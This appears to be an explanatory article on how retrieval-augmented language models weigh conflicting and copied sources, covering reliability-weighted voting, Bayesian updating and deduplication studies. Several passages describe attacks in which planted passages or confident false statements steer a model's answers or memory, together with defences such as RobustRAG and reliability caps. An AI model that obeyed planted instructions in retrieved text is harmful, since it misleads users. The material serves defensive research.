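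When a question has many possible answers, the most popular answer can be right even if most votes are wrong. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, studied the labels that large groups of paid workers give to images. They assumed that there are L possible labels and that workers' errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. In a large enough group, the most popular label is then almost certain to be right if the workers' average accuracy is above 1/L. With ten labels, an average of just over 10 per cent is enough, because the wrong votes are divided among nine labels.

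Giving every voter equal weight discards information when some are more reliable than others. For yes-or-no questions, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for an independent voter with reliability r is the log-odds of being right, ln(r/(1 − r)). A source adds the same term under the odds rule, so the weighted vote gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with even prior odds. With L possible answers, the weight becomes ln[(L − 1)r/(1 − r)].

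The logarithm can give a source infinite weight when r is only an estimate. For example, a source that has passed all of its first five checks has an estimated reliability of 1. Li and Yu therefore propose the simpler weight Lr − 1, which never exceeds L − 1. It is proportional to a straight-line approximation of the logarithm that is nearly exact for sources whose reliability is close to that of random guessing.

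### Estimating the facts and the sources together

Truth discovery methods estimate the reliabilities from the disagreements themselves. In 1979, Dawid and Skene modelled each observer with a table of how often that observer reports each answer when a given answer is true. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, then alternates between estimating the tables from the answers and updating the answers from the tables. TruthFinder (2007) applied a similar loop to websites. A fact's confidence score rises when trustworthy sites state it, and a site's trust score rises when it states facts with high confidence scores. In 2015, Google researchers applied the idea at web scale with Knowledge-Based Trust, which also estimated the errors of the programs that extracted facts from pages, so that a site would not lose trust because a program had misread it.

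Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a version for language models called Reliability-Aware RAG. For each source, it retrieves the three best-matching documents and gives only those to the model, which writes a short answer or "I don't know".

A filter then checks whether the documents support the answer, because models tend to answer from their training when the documents lack the information. When Llama3-8B received irrelevant documents with questions from TriviaQA, it answered "I don't know" only 51 per cent of the time. In another 26 per cent of cases it gave the correct answer, which the documents did not contain. Without a filter, the source would get credit for these correct answers. The filter replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which raised the share of those responses to 91 per cent.

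Next, the system groups answers by meaning, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as the same answer. It puts two answers in one group if a language-inference model predicts that each implies the other. The group with the largest total weight wins.

The weights come from a loop that runs before the system goes into use, on questions generated from the sources' own documents. Every source starts with a weight of 1. The system holds a vote on each question, then estimates each source's reliability w as the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know". The source's new weight is

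v = Nw − 1,

and the system votes again, until the weights settle. In Li and Yu's formula the multiplier is the number of possible answers. Open questions have no fixed list of answers, so Hwang and colleagues use the number of sources, since N sources can give at most N different answers.

Here is an invented example in which five sources each give the year when four towns got their station:

| Source | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
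|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County archive | 1880 | 1872 | 1891 | 1868 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Railway museum | 1880 | 1872 | 1891 | 1868 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Travel blog | 1880 | 1875 | 1889 | 1886 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Forum | 1878 | 1872 | 1893 | 1886 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Tourist site | 1885 | 1870 | 1890 | 1886 | 0.25 | −1 |

In round 1, with equal votes, the winners are 1880, 1872, 1891 and 1886. The archive and the museum each match three of the four winners, so for both, w is 0.75 and v is 5 × 0.75 − 1, or 2.75. The blog and the forum match two each, and the tourist site matches one.

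In round 2, the archive and the museum give 1868 a combined 5.5 votes in town 4, against 3.25 for 1886, so 1868 wins. The other winners stay the same. The archive and the museum now match every winner and get a weight of 4. A third round changes nothing. The majority on town 4 loses because its sources seldom agreed with any others on the other towns.

### What the choice of weight changes

In the original station example, the odds rule favours the archive (0.9) over the blog and the forum (0.6 each) by four to one. Not every plausible weight gives that result:

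| Weight | Archive | Blog and forum together | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 2 | Blog and forum |
| Reliability, r | 0.9 | 1.2 | Blog and forum |
| 3r − 1 (three sources) | 1.7 | 1.6 | Archive |
| 2r − 1 (two possible answers) | 0.8 | 0.4 | Archive |
| Log-odds | 2.2 | 0.8 | Archive |

Using reliability r directly as the weight fails because a source that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question still gets half a vote. Two such sources would have 1.0 votes between them and beat the archive. The weight should be zero for a source that is only guessing. On a yes-or-no question, 2r − 1 meets this requirement, but 3r − 1 reaches zero at a reliability of one third, so it gives the blog and the forum too much weight. Even 2r − 1 underrates very reliable sources because it is linear. It gives the archive a lead of only 2 to 1 over the blog and forum combined, compared with 2.7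 to 1 for log-odds.

Because the multiplier depends on the number of sources, adding a source can also change the answer, even if that source has nothing on this town. With a fourth source of this kind, the weights become 4r − 1. The archive then has 2.6 votes and the other two sources have 2.8 together, so their answer now wins. As N grows, the weights become nearly proportional to the plain reliabilities. Hwang and colleagues note that the multiplier can be capped, and a sensible cap would be the number of plausible answers to the question.

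### Results against plain voting

In the main tests, each simulated source had documents on about 60 per cent of the questions. In the harshest of these tests, each of the nine sources was right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama3-8B on Natural Questions.

| Sources right only 10% of the time | Equal votes | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote with known reliabilities |
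|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 of 9 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 of 9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 of 9 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Weighting votes by estimated reliability did no better than equal votes when one source was bad, but when seven were bad it scored 23 points higher and matched the vote that used the known reliabilities.

Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so the system starts with the most reliable one and works down until four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent. Using the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had anything relevant, gave an accuracy of 68.9 per cent.

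Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X, checking their claims against Google News results. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, and the shares of claims that fact-checks supported were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The system judged 95 and 93 per cent of the politicians' claims correctly, but only 80 per cent of the X account's, where always answering "true" would have been right 74 per cent of the time. Journalists and fact-checkers had often covered these claims, and Hwang and colleagues expect specialised subjects to be harder.

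### The circularity objection

A source gains weight by agreeing with the winning answers, which are the ones that heavily weighted sources support. Several wrong sources could therefore raise each other's weights by agreeing. If the blog, the forum and the tourist site had agreed on wrong years for all four towns, the loop would have given them the top weight and given the archive and the museum −1 each.

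The loop can also go wrong without collusion. Suppose the archive, the blog and the forum answer a very large number of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors and reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. An equal vote is right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than following the archive alone. But the archive matches the majority 82 per cent of the time and the other two each match it 76 per cent of the time, because each source's own vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. The new weights are 1.46 for the archive and 1.28 for each of the other two. The blog and the forum together can still outvote the archive, so the next round changes nothing, and more questions would not help.

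The answers nevertheless contain enough information to recover the reliabilities. Two independent sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are a and b, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The archive agrees with the blog 58 per cent of the time and with the forum 58 per cent of the time, while the blog and the forum agree 52 per cent of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the archive and 0.04 for the blog and the forum. For the archive, (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so a is either 0.9 or 0.1. A method that fits the whole pattern of agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, can use this information, but a loop that compares each source only with the current winner may miss it.

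The objection holds if the method relies on agreement alone. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, source reliabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same pattern of answers, and every estimated answer would be wrong. No amount of agreement can rule this out, which is the bootstrapping problem that Merdes and colleagues describe. The method therefore needs either the assumption that the archive is right more often than not or a few questions with checked answers. It doesn't require knowing in advance that the archive is the best source.

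Li and Yu prove a limit on the error for one round of reweighting on yes-or-no questions, when M independent sources answer every question. It requires an average reliability of at least

1/2 + 1/M + √[(M − 1) ln 2/(2M²)].

The average must be about 0.57 with 100 sources and about 0.80 with nine. With three sources, the formula gives 1.11, which no average can reach. The loop may still work below these thresholds, by chance or because the sources differ a great deal, but the proof doesn't cover those cases. Above the threshold, the limit on the error falls as the sources answer more questions.

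These conditions explain how Reliability-Aware RAG coped with seven bad sources out of nine. Each question had one correct answer and nine invented wrong ones. A bad source was right 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, so it was in effect guessing among the ten. If all nine sources answer, the correct answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each wrong answer gets about 0.7. On yes-or-no questions with the same reliabilities, the wrong answer would get 6.5 votes on average, and the loop would give the bad sources more weight. The same would happen if the bad sources copied one wrong answer from each other.

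### A guarantee against planted passages

A system can also limit the damage from bad passages without estimating any source's reliability. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defense against attackers who plant a few passages among the search results. In ordinary RAG, instructions in a single planted passage can control the whole answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers.

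For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. This guarantees that an attacker cannot change the winning answer if that answer's lead among the sound passages is larger than the number of planted passages. For example, suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them planted. If six of the nine sound passages support one answer and three support another, the planted passage can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4.

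Free-text answers need another way of counting because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. With ten answers and the standard settings, a keyword must occur in at least two answers to be kept, so one planted passage cannot introduce a word by itself. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. For longer texts, an alternative method adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages at each step. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which limits its influence.

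Xiang and colleagues could guarantee that Mistral-7B would answer 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly when one passage in ten was planted. Without an attack, it answered 81 per cent correctly. On short free-text questions about recent news, the keyword method answered 71 per cent correctly and guaranteed correct answers to 38 per cent. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantees allow for. Planted instructions made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the news questions with ordinary RAG and 12 per cent with the keyword method.

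The guarantee applies to a set of test questions. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answers and which passages are sound, so a running system cannot calculate it for a new answer. It also depends on useful sound passages outnumbering malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. That is true for a reader who knows nothing about the sources, but one who knows their records can sometimes tell that the minority is right, as in the station example. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of bad sources from one to seven out of nine, RobustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67.6 to 20.1 per cent, below that of the equal vote by source.

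### Updating probabilities in code

Unlike a vote, a full Bayesian update gives a probability as well as a winner. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to forecast outcomes from documents that an AI agent has already collected. The model processes one document at a time and labels how strongly it supports each outcome. Code converts the labels into likelihoods and multiplies them by a prior. The prior comes from historical data where possible and otherwise from a model call that includes no documents. The model's input never includes the running total, so an early document cannot affect how the model labels a later one.

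The system also recalculates the forecast with each document left out in turn, to show how much that document mattered. In the station example, the probability of a station by 1900 is 0.80 with all three pages. It falls to 0.31 without the archive and rises to 0.86 without the blog. Readers can therefore check whether the archive was decisive instead of relying on a model's written explanation.

For each of five models, LEAP was 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than a single prompt containing all the documents. To find out why, Chen and colleagues tested a subset of the questions further, using a score that combines several kinds of forecast. The single prompt scored 0.65, or 0.67 with LEAP's prior, and LEAP scored 0.73. Averaging the probabilities from the separate documents scored 0.68, so the Bayesian combination accounted for part of LEAP's gain. LEAP also cut the calibration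 error from 18.4 to 8.8 points. Without its prior, however, LEAP scored 0.64 and its calibration error rose to 21.3 points.

None of this requires a track record for any source, because the model judges a document's strength from its text. Reliability sampling repeats the same reading and reduces a document's influence when the readings differ. But it measures only how consistently the model reads the document, so a false page with a clear message would keep its influence.

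*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) combines evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory instead of Bayes' rule, so part of a page's support can stay unassigned to represent ignorance. A small model scores how strongly each page supports each answer. If there are M possible answers and a page's scores add up to E, each answer gets its score divided by E + M, and M/(E + M) stays unassigned. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the archive scores 8 for a station by 1900 while the blog and the forum score 3 each against it. The archive's answer then gets 0.8 of its support, with 0.2 unassigned. For the blog and the forum, the split is 0.6 and 0.4.

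The system combines the pages one after another. When it combines the archive with the blog, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. By default, it adds 60 per cent of the conflict to the unassigned share and divides the rest between the answers in proportion to their unopposed support. The system answers directly if the final unassigned share is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is from 0.35 to 0.65, and declines to answer if it is above 0.65.

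However, this rule's result depends on the order of the pages. If the archive comes first, the final unassigned share is 0.31, and the system states without qualification that the town had no station by 1900. If the archive comes last, the share is 0.44, and the system reports a disagreement. Multiplying likelihoods, as LEAP does, would give the same result in either order.

On a set of questions with ambiguous evidence, EvidentialRAG made unsupported statements in 34.8 per cent of responses, compared with 45.3 per cent for the best competing system. It acknowledged the conflict without choosing a side in 51.2 per cent of cases, compared with 35.2 per cent. Hossain and colleagues adjusted both EvidentialRAG figures after a human audit. Some of the improvement came from declining to answer more often (39.2 per cent against 25.1 per cent). EvidentialRAG also had a higher score on a separate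 measure of factuality, 47.1 against 38.5, so declining more often was not the only cause.

### Updating needs reliabilities that differ

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested whether the Bayesian arithmetic helps. His system stores what an AI agent has learned as probabilities, such as an 87 per cent chance that a person works for a certain company, and updates them after each conversation. In a test of 385 questions about long conversations, he replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the newest value. A language model grader accepted 72.5 per cent of the answers with the simple rule and 69.6 per cent with the Bayesian update.

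The conversations contained few real contradictions, and the system gave every statement the same reliability. Singh then simulated sequences of contradictory statements. With equal reliabilities, the update found the current value 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for keeping the newest statement. When the reliabilities differed and matched how trustworthy the statements were, the update was right every time, while keeping the newest statement was still right 74 per cent of the time.

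In practice the reliabilities must be estimated, and Singh had a model do this from the wording of the statements. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "I think" lowered it. In invented conversations where confident statements were usually true, the update again scored 100 per cent, against 67 per cent for keeping the newest value and 90 per cent for a language model that read every statement. The update scored 0 per cent in conversations where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant.

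An attacker can easily produce confident wording, so Singh capped each statement's reliability according to the channel it came through. With a cap of 0.2 on web content, 50 false statements could not overturn four trusted ones. The defence works for any number of statements if the cap is at most 0.5, because a statement with a reliability of 0.5 adds nothing to the log-odds. But at 0.55 each statement adds 0.2, so 50 add 10, which is more than four independent statements with a reliability of 0.9 add together. The cap also blocks true corrections, and accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent when these came through a channel capped at 0.3.

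### Correct arithmetic and the reasons it leaves out

Code that adds log-odds passes the test of swapping the archive's and the blog's track records. It also ignores the pages' order and tone, provided that the model extracts the answers correctly. With respect to track records, the whole system is sensitive to reasons even if the language model inside it is not, because the code always uses the number once it is available.

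The weights omit other reasons to trust or doubt a source. Reliability-Aware RAG, like the site ratings, gives a source one weight for all subjects. It also gives a full vote to a page whose dates imply that the station opened before its line arrived, because the filter checks only whether the page supports the answer.

Reading the sources separately makes some reasons harder to use. Suppose the museum's page explains that the archive has confused the town with another of the same name, but doesn't give the date when this town got its station. This is an undercutting defeater, so the archive's vote should be removed. But the model, reading the museum's page alone, returns "I don't know", and the archive keeps its full weight. A system could first read the pages together and set the archive's reliability for this question to 0.5, and the code would then count the votes correctly. However,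 the language model would then have to reason about how one document bears on another, which the vote was designed to avoid.

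## Repeated, copied and related documents

A vote that reads every page separately cannot tell when one page has copied another. Suppose that in the station example the forum post (C) is missing, and the travel blog's article (B) appears word for word on six websites, the blog included. The archive (A) still has a reliability of 0.9 and the blog 0.6. A system that treats the six copies as independent reports divides the archive's odds by 1.5 six times:

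9 / 1.5⁶ = 0.79.

That is a probability of about 0.44 that the town had a station by 1900. Counting the article once gives odds of 9/1.5, or 6, and a probability of about 0.86. The copies reverse the answer without adding evidence from another timetable. A weighted vote makes the same mistake if it treats each website as a separate source.

### Sources that are partly related

Many documents lie somewhere between a copy and an independent report. Two local historians may both have visited the archive but taken some of their dates from the same guidebook. There is a standard formula for such cases, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. If k sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are together worth

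k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With ρ = 0 they are worth k, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one.

The formula applies to averaging estimates, and assumes that the errors are normally distributed, with the same variance for every source and the same correlation for every pair. If six people estimate the length of a platform and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the average has a sixth of the variance of one estimate. Shared errors do not cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the six estimates count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more estimates with the same correlation could never raise this number above two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as k grows.

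The formula is only an approximation for the station question, because the error in a yes-or-no report cannot be normally distributed. Under the formula, six reports like the blog's, with a correlation of 0.5, would be equivalent to 1.7 independent reports. The probability of a station by 1900 would then be about 0.82, much closer to the result for one report than for six.

### Repetition against credibility

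Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition can outweigh a more credible source, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset so that the models could not answer from memory. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each description was a plain table, so that writing style could not affect which one a model chose.

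The sources were also invented. They included government registries, people with ordinary names, newspapers such as the Herald of a fictional town, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between two answers, and the shift in their probabilities showed its preference.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. The overall order of preference was government, newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models favoured both government and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

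This order is a reasonable first guess for facts that a registry would record, such as a date of birth. The experiment cannot show whether the order is correct, because its sources were invented and have no track record. The order also differs somewhat from the answers the models gave when Schuster and colleagues asked them directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger in 139, and it was significantly reversed in 38.

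The next experiment set one government table against social media sources that agreed with each other. Its three versions separate the effect of a second source from the effect of seeing the same text twice. The last column gives the average change in the models' preference, in percentage points, compared with one table on each side.

| Version | Social media side | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 |
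| One-table majority | One table, with both users named above it | 6.17 |
| Repetition | The same table twice, from the same user | 30.04 |

In the first and third versions, every model switched to the social media side. In the second, the models kept their preference for the government. Repeating the table therefore made a large difference, even without a second user. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table was repeated.

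The result for plain repetition is clearly an error. The one-table result is harder to judge, because it was unclear from the prompt whether the two users had found the information separately or one had copied the other.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This helped only a little, and in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference.

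They had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, called the student, and kept the original model fixed as the teacher. The student saw a pair of tables either once each or with one of them repeated. In both cases, the training pushed its answer towards the teacher's answer without repetition. The quantity to minimise was

0.2 × KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition).

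The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second removes the effect of the extra copy. Schuster and colleagues trained with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested with government and social media sources. They also added a prompt about credibility at test time, so the results reflect the training and the prompt together. In conflicts between a government table and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points, retaining 72.5 per cent of its original size. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the repetition effect fell by 78.3 per cent.

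The training may have a drawback, because it also made the models' answers to the two-table majority more like their answers to the one-table majority, where a second user had counted for little. A model that has learned to ignore a repeated table may also ignore two witnesses who independently give the same details. All of these results come from a forced choice between two answers without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

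### Paraphrases and reprints

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar effect with real web pages. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, with at least one document on each side of every question. In the main test, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were either different pages or paraphrases of a single page.

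The different pages changed between 63 and 68 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and the paraphrases changed between 70 and 77 per cent. However, it took fewer different pages than paraphrases to change an answer. When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.27 different pages or 1.67 paraphrases. With one or two documents, the different pages changed more answers, but with more documents the paraphrases did.

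Some of the gap may come from document quality rather than counting. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and its clear prose may persuade other models more than a paragraph from the open web. By the dataset's own labels, most of the web documents were also weak, with few citations or experts. Repetition had less effect when the model already had one document from each side, although this was consistent only for Llama-3.1-70B. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a point on average.

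News articles are a more familiar case, because many newspapers print the same agency story. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. With no report, the models accepted almost none. The table shows the share they accepted after one report, after three identical reports from different outlets, and after the same three reports with a note that they were reprints of one agency story.

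| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation, and the note had no significant effect on them. The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 62 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate.

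Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note best but went too far. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 per cent. Instead it fell to zero, and the model also rejected all the true claims about invented people that came with the same note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not use it to count sources. This is safe for a filter meant only to keep out lies, but it would also exclude true stories that come from an agency.

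### Splitting and merging the same words

A developer can change how much a document counts by changing how its text is divided into records, without copying or rewriting it. Retrieval systems usually cut pages into passages and give each passage to the model as a separate record. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) moved only the boundaries between records and kept the words and their order the same.

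Presenting four 40-word passages from one document as four records instead of one raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points, across four small open models and two sets of questions. Merging four passages from separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9.13 to 31.79 points. A system therefore gives a long page extra influence by splitting it into several records, and reduces the influence of separate pages by merging them.

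Four records also contain more headings and identifiers than one, which could account for part of the effect. In a second version, both prompts had the same six slots, the same headings and the same length, and only the number of slots containing text differed. The effect shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. It was still positive in all 16 comparisons, and in 12 of them the confidence interval excluded zero.

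Liu and colleagues propose grouping documents by origin before the model sees them. Within each group, the system removes exact duplicates and presents the passages that add something as one record. If the archive has one page on the station and another on the line, both stay in the prompt as a single record. This is better than keeping one representative page and deleting the others, because a deleted page may contain the detail that settles the question. In the experiment, adding three more passages from the same document to a single record raised its influence by 2.91 to 29.82 points.

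The method needs a person or an earlier part of the system to group the documents. Liu and colleagues took their groups from human annotations and web addresses. Grouping determines only what the model receives, and models respond to it differently. In a test with invented products, Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different styles from a single marketing brief. Splitting these into four records helped the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but hurt it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. With four independent sources, Qwen3-8B gained 41 points from splitting when the texts came in one order and lost 50 in the reverse order. A developer who groups documents correctly would still have to check how the chosen model responds to the groups.

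### Finding out which documents are related

The obvious way to find copies is to compare texts. Metales and colleagues did this for 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, using a program that finds shared runs of five words. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 per cent of the articles. The true share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 per cent of the collection and so left out many matching articles.

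They then labelled 150 of the matching pairs. Of these, 52 came from agency stories, 40 from sharing between newspapers with the same owner, and 22 from other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login pages and standard templates. The rest were mostly press releases.

The program found 92 per cent of reprints with light editing, of the kind a local paper might do. It found none of 600 rewrites by three language models, which had the same facts in new words. Even 92 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds if a system accepts a claim as soon as two apparently separate sources support it. An attacker who sends out ten edited copies of one story needs only one to go unrecognised, and the probability of that is

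1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57.

Each extra copy increases the attacker's chance of success.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, based on the names, dates and numbers in an article. A rewrite usually keeps these, while independent reporting tends to add new ones. If fewer than 40 per cent of the items in the later article are new, the test treats it as a copy. This caught 81 to 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists add their own details when they rework an agency story or a press release.

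Filtering on these tests can still greatly reduce how many false claims a model accepts. When Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, Phi-4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of them. They then applied both tests and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. Acceptance fell to 9 per cent for plain copies, 14 per cent for rewrites, and 34 per cent for rewrites with invented details. The filter also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points with Phi-4 and 10 points with Llama 3.2.

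Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that sees only the reports can always tell copying from independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for grouping. For example, two pages may give the same date in the same words because one copied the other, or because each writer read the same inscription on the station wall. The second page adds evidence only if its writer read the inscription. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the text, such as an agency credit, a publication date or a record of who interviewed whom.

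Bara also tested a similarity-based grouping method on reports that language models had written from synthetic documents. Changing how the reports were presented changed the number of groups it found by 1.4 on average. Quadrupling the number of underlying sources changed it by only 0.04, so the method responded to the form of the reports and hardly at all to their sources.

Ignoring shared origins can cause severe errors. Bara combined reports from a single source as if they were independent, increasing their number from 1 to 32. The resulting range of likely values included the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report but 26 per cent of the time with 32, because the extra reports narrowed the range without making its centre more accurate.

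### Two papers from one trial

Clinical trials usually have registration numbers, which give medicine some of the outside information that news lacks. One trial can produce a main paper and several later analyses. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link these reports and treat them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

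One of their cases concerns the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model starts with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. It could add a later analysis of the STRIVE data or a paper on a separate trial called ARISE. Both support the claim, but only ARISE tested it on new patients.

In the recognition task, the model received both additions and had to identify the independent one. In the second task, it received the claim, the first paper and one addition, and had to assess the evidence as a whole and mark whether the addition was independent corroboration. The two tasks ran in separate calls, so the model could not use its answer from the first task in the second.

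GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 out of 10 calls for each of three medical questions, whichever paper came first. But in the second task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 out of 5 calls for each question. It correctly treated exact repeats and empty updates as adding nothing in all 45 calls. GPT-5.5 apparently mistook the later paper for a new study because its title and results were new. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish identifying a cue such as shared origin from letting it affect a judgement.

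Krishna and colleagues also tried grouping by study on two further questions, about early HIV treatment and lung cancer. The prompt still included every paper, but added study identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 4 out of 5 calls to none on both questions, and it continued to credit the independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, still made the error in every call. Ministral-3-8B improved from five errors to none on the lung cancer question, but its answers on the HIV question failed the format checks.

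The contrast is striking, but the sample is small. The study covers 14 hand-picked medical questions, and only five of them isolate the difference between a repeated trial and an independent one. Five identical calls show that a model's answer is stable, but they do not add cases. The outcome is also scored only as yes or no, so it does not measure how much the second paper raised the model's confidence in the claim. A small increase may be justified if a later analysis adds information, such as results over a longer period.

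On the kidney disease question, GPT-5.5 avoided the error in all five calls once the prompt stated a general rule about papers from the same study. It could therefore apply the distinction, and may have been using a looser idea of "independent" before. That would help explain the mistake, but a system that counted the marks the model made without the rule would still find more studies than exist.

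### Counting each source once

If models overcount related reports, they can be told to count each source once. This is the right correction for copies, but it discards evidence when reports share a source and also contain some separate information. Shao and colleagues measured how much evidence is lost.

The experiment uses 2,976 artificial cases in which the correct probability is known. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which produces three reports. Each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right. The cases vary in how dependent reports from the same source are, measured as the correlation between one report being right and another being right. This correlation is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

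To produce a given level of dependence, the source first gets the fact right with probability a, and each report then reverses what the source has with probability e. At full dependence, a is 0.65 and e is 0, so the three reports are always identical. At zero dependence, a is 1 and e is 0.35, so each report makes its own mistakes. At a dependence of 0.3, a is about 0.75 and e is about 0.20. The probability that all three reports say "yes" is then

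0.75 × 0.80³ + 0.25 × 0.20³ ≈ 0.39

if the true answer is yes, and about 0.13 if it is no. With unrounded figures, the three reports together multiply the odds by about 2.9. One report alone multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. On the log-odds scale, the three are therefore worth 1.70 reports.

The table gives this value for each level of dependence, next to the value from the correlation formula. The last two columns show the average error of two simple rules, one that uses only the first report from each source and one that treats all six reports as independent. The error is the squared difference between the rule's probability and the correct one.

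| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correlation formula | Error, first report only | Error, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.0447 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0296 |

The correlation formula is exact when documents are fully independent or fully dependent, and gives them slightly too much weight in between. Counting related documents once is better than counting each of them when dependence is high but worse when it is low, so neither rule is safe for a developer who does not know how closely the documents are related.

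Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models the cases and all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. Without further instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. At zero dependence, their answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 and 744 of 744 cases, respectively. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude's and GPT's answers both matched the result of that rule to within 0.001 in all 744 cases, and their average error rose by 0.044.

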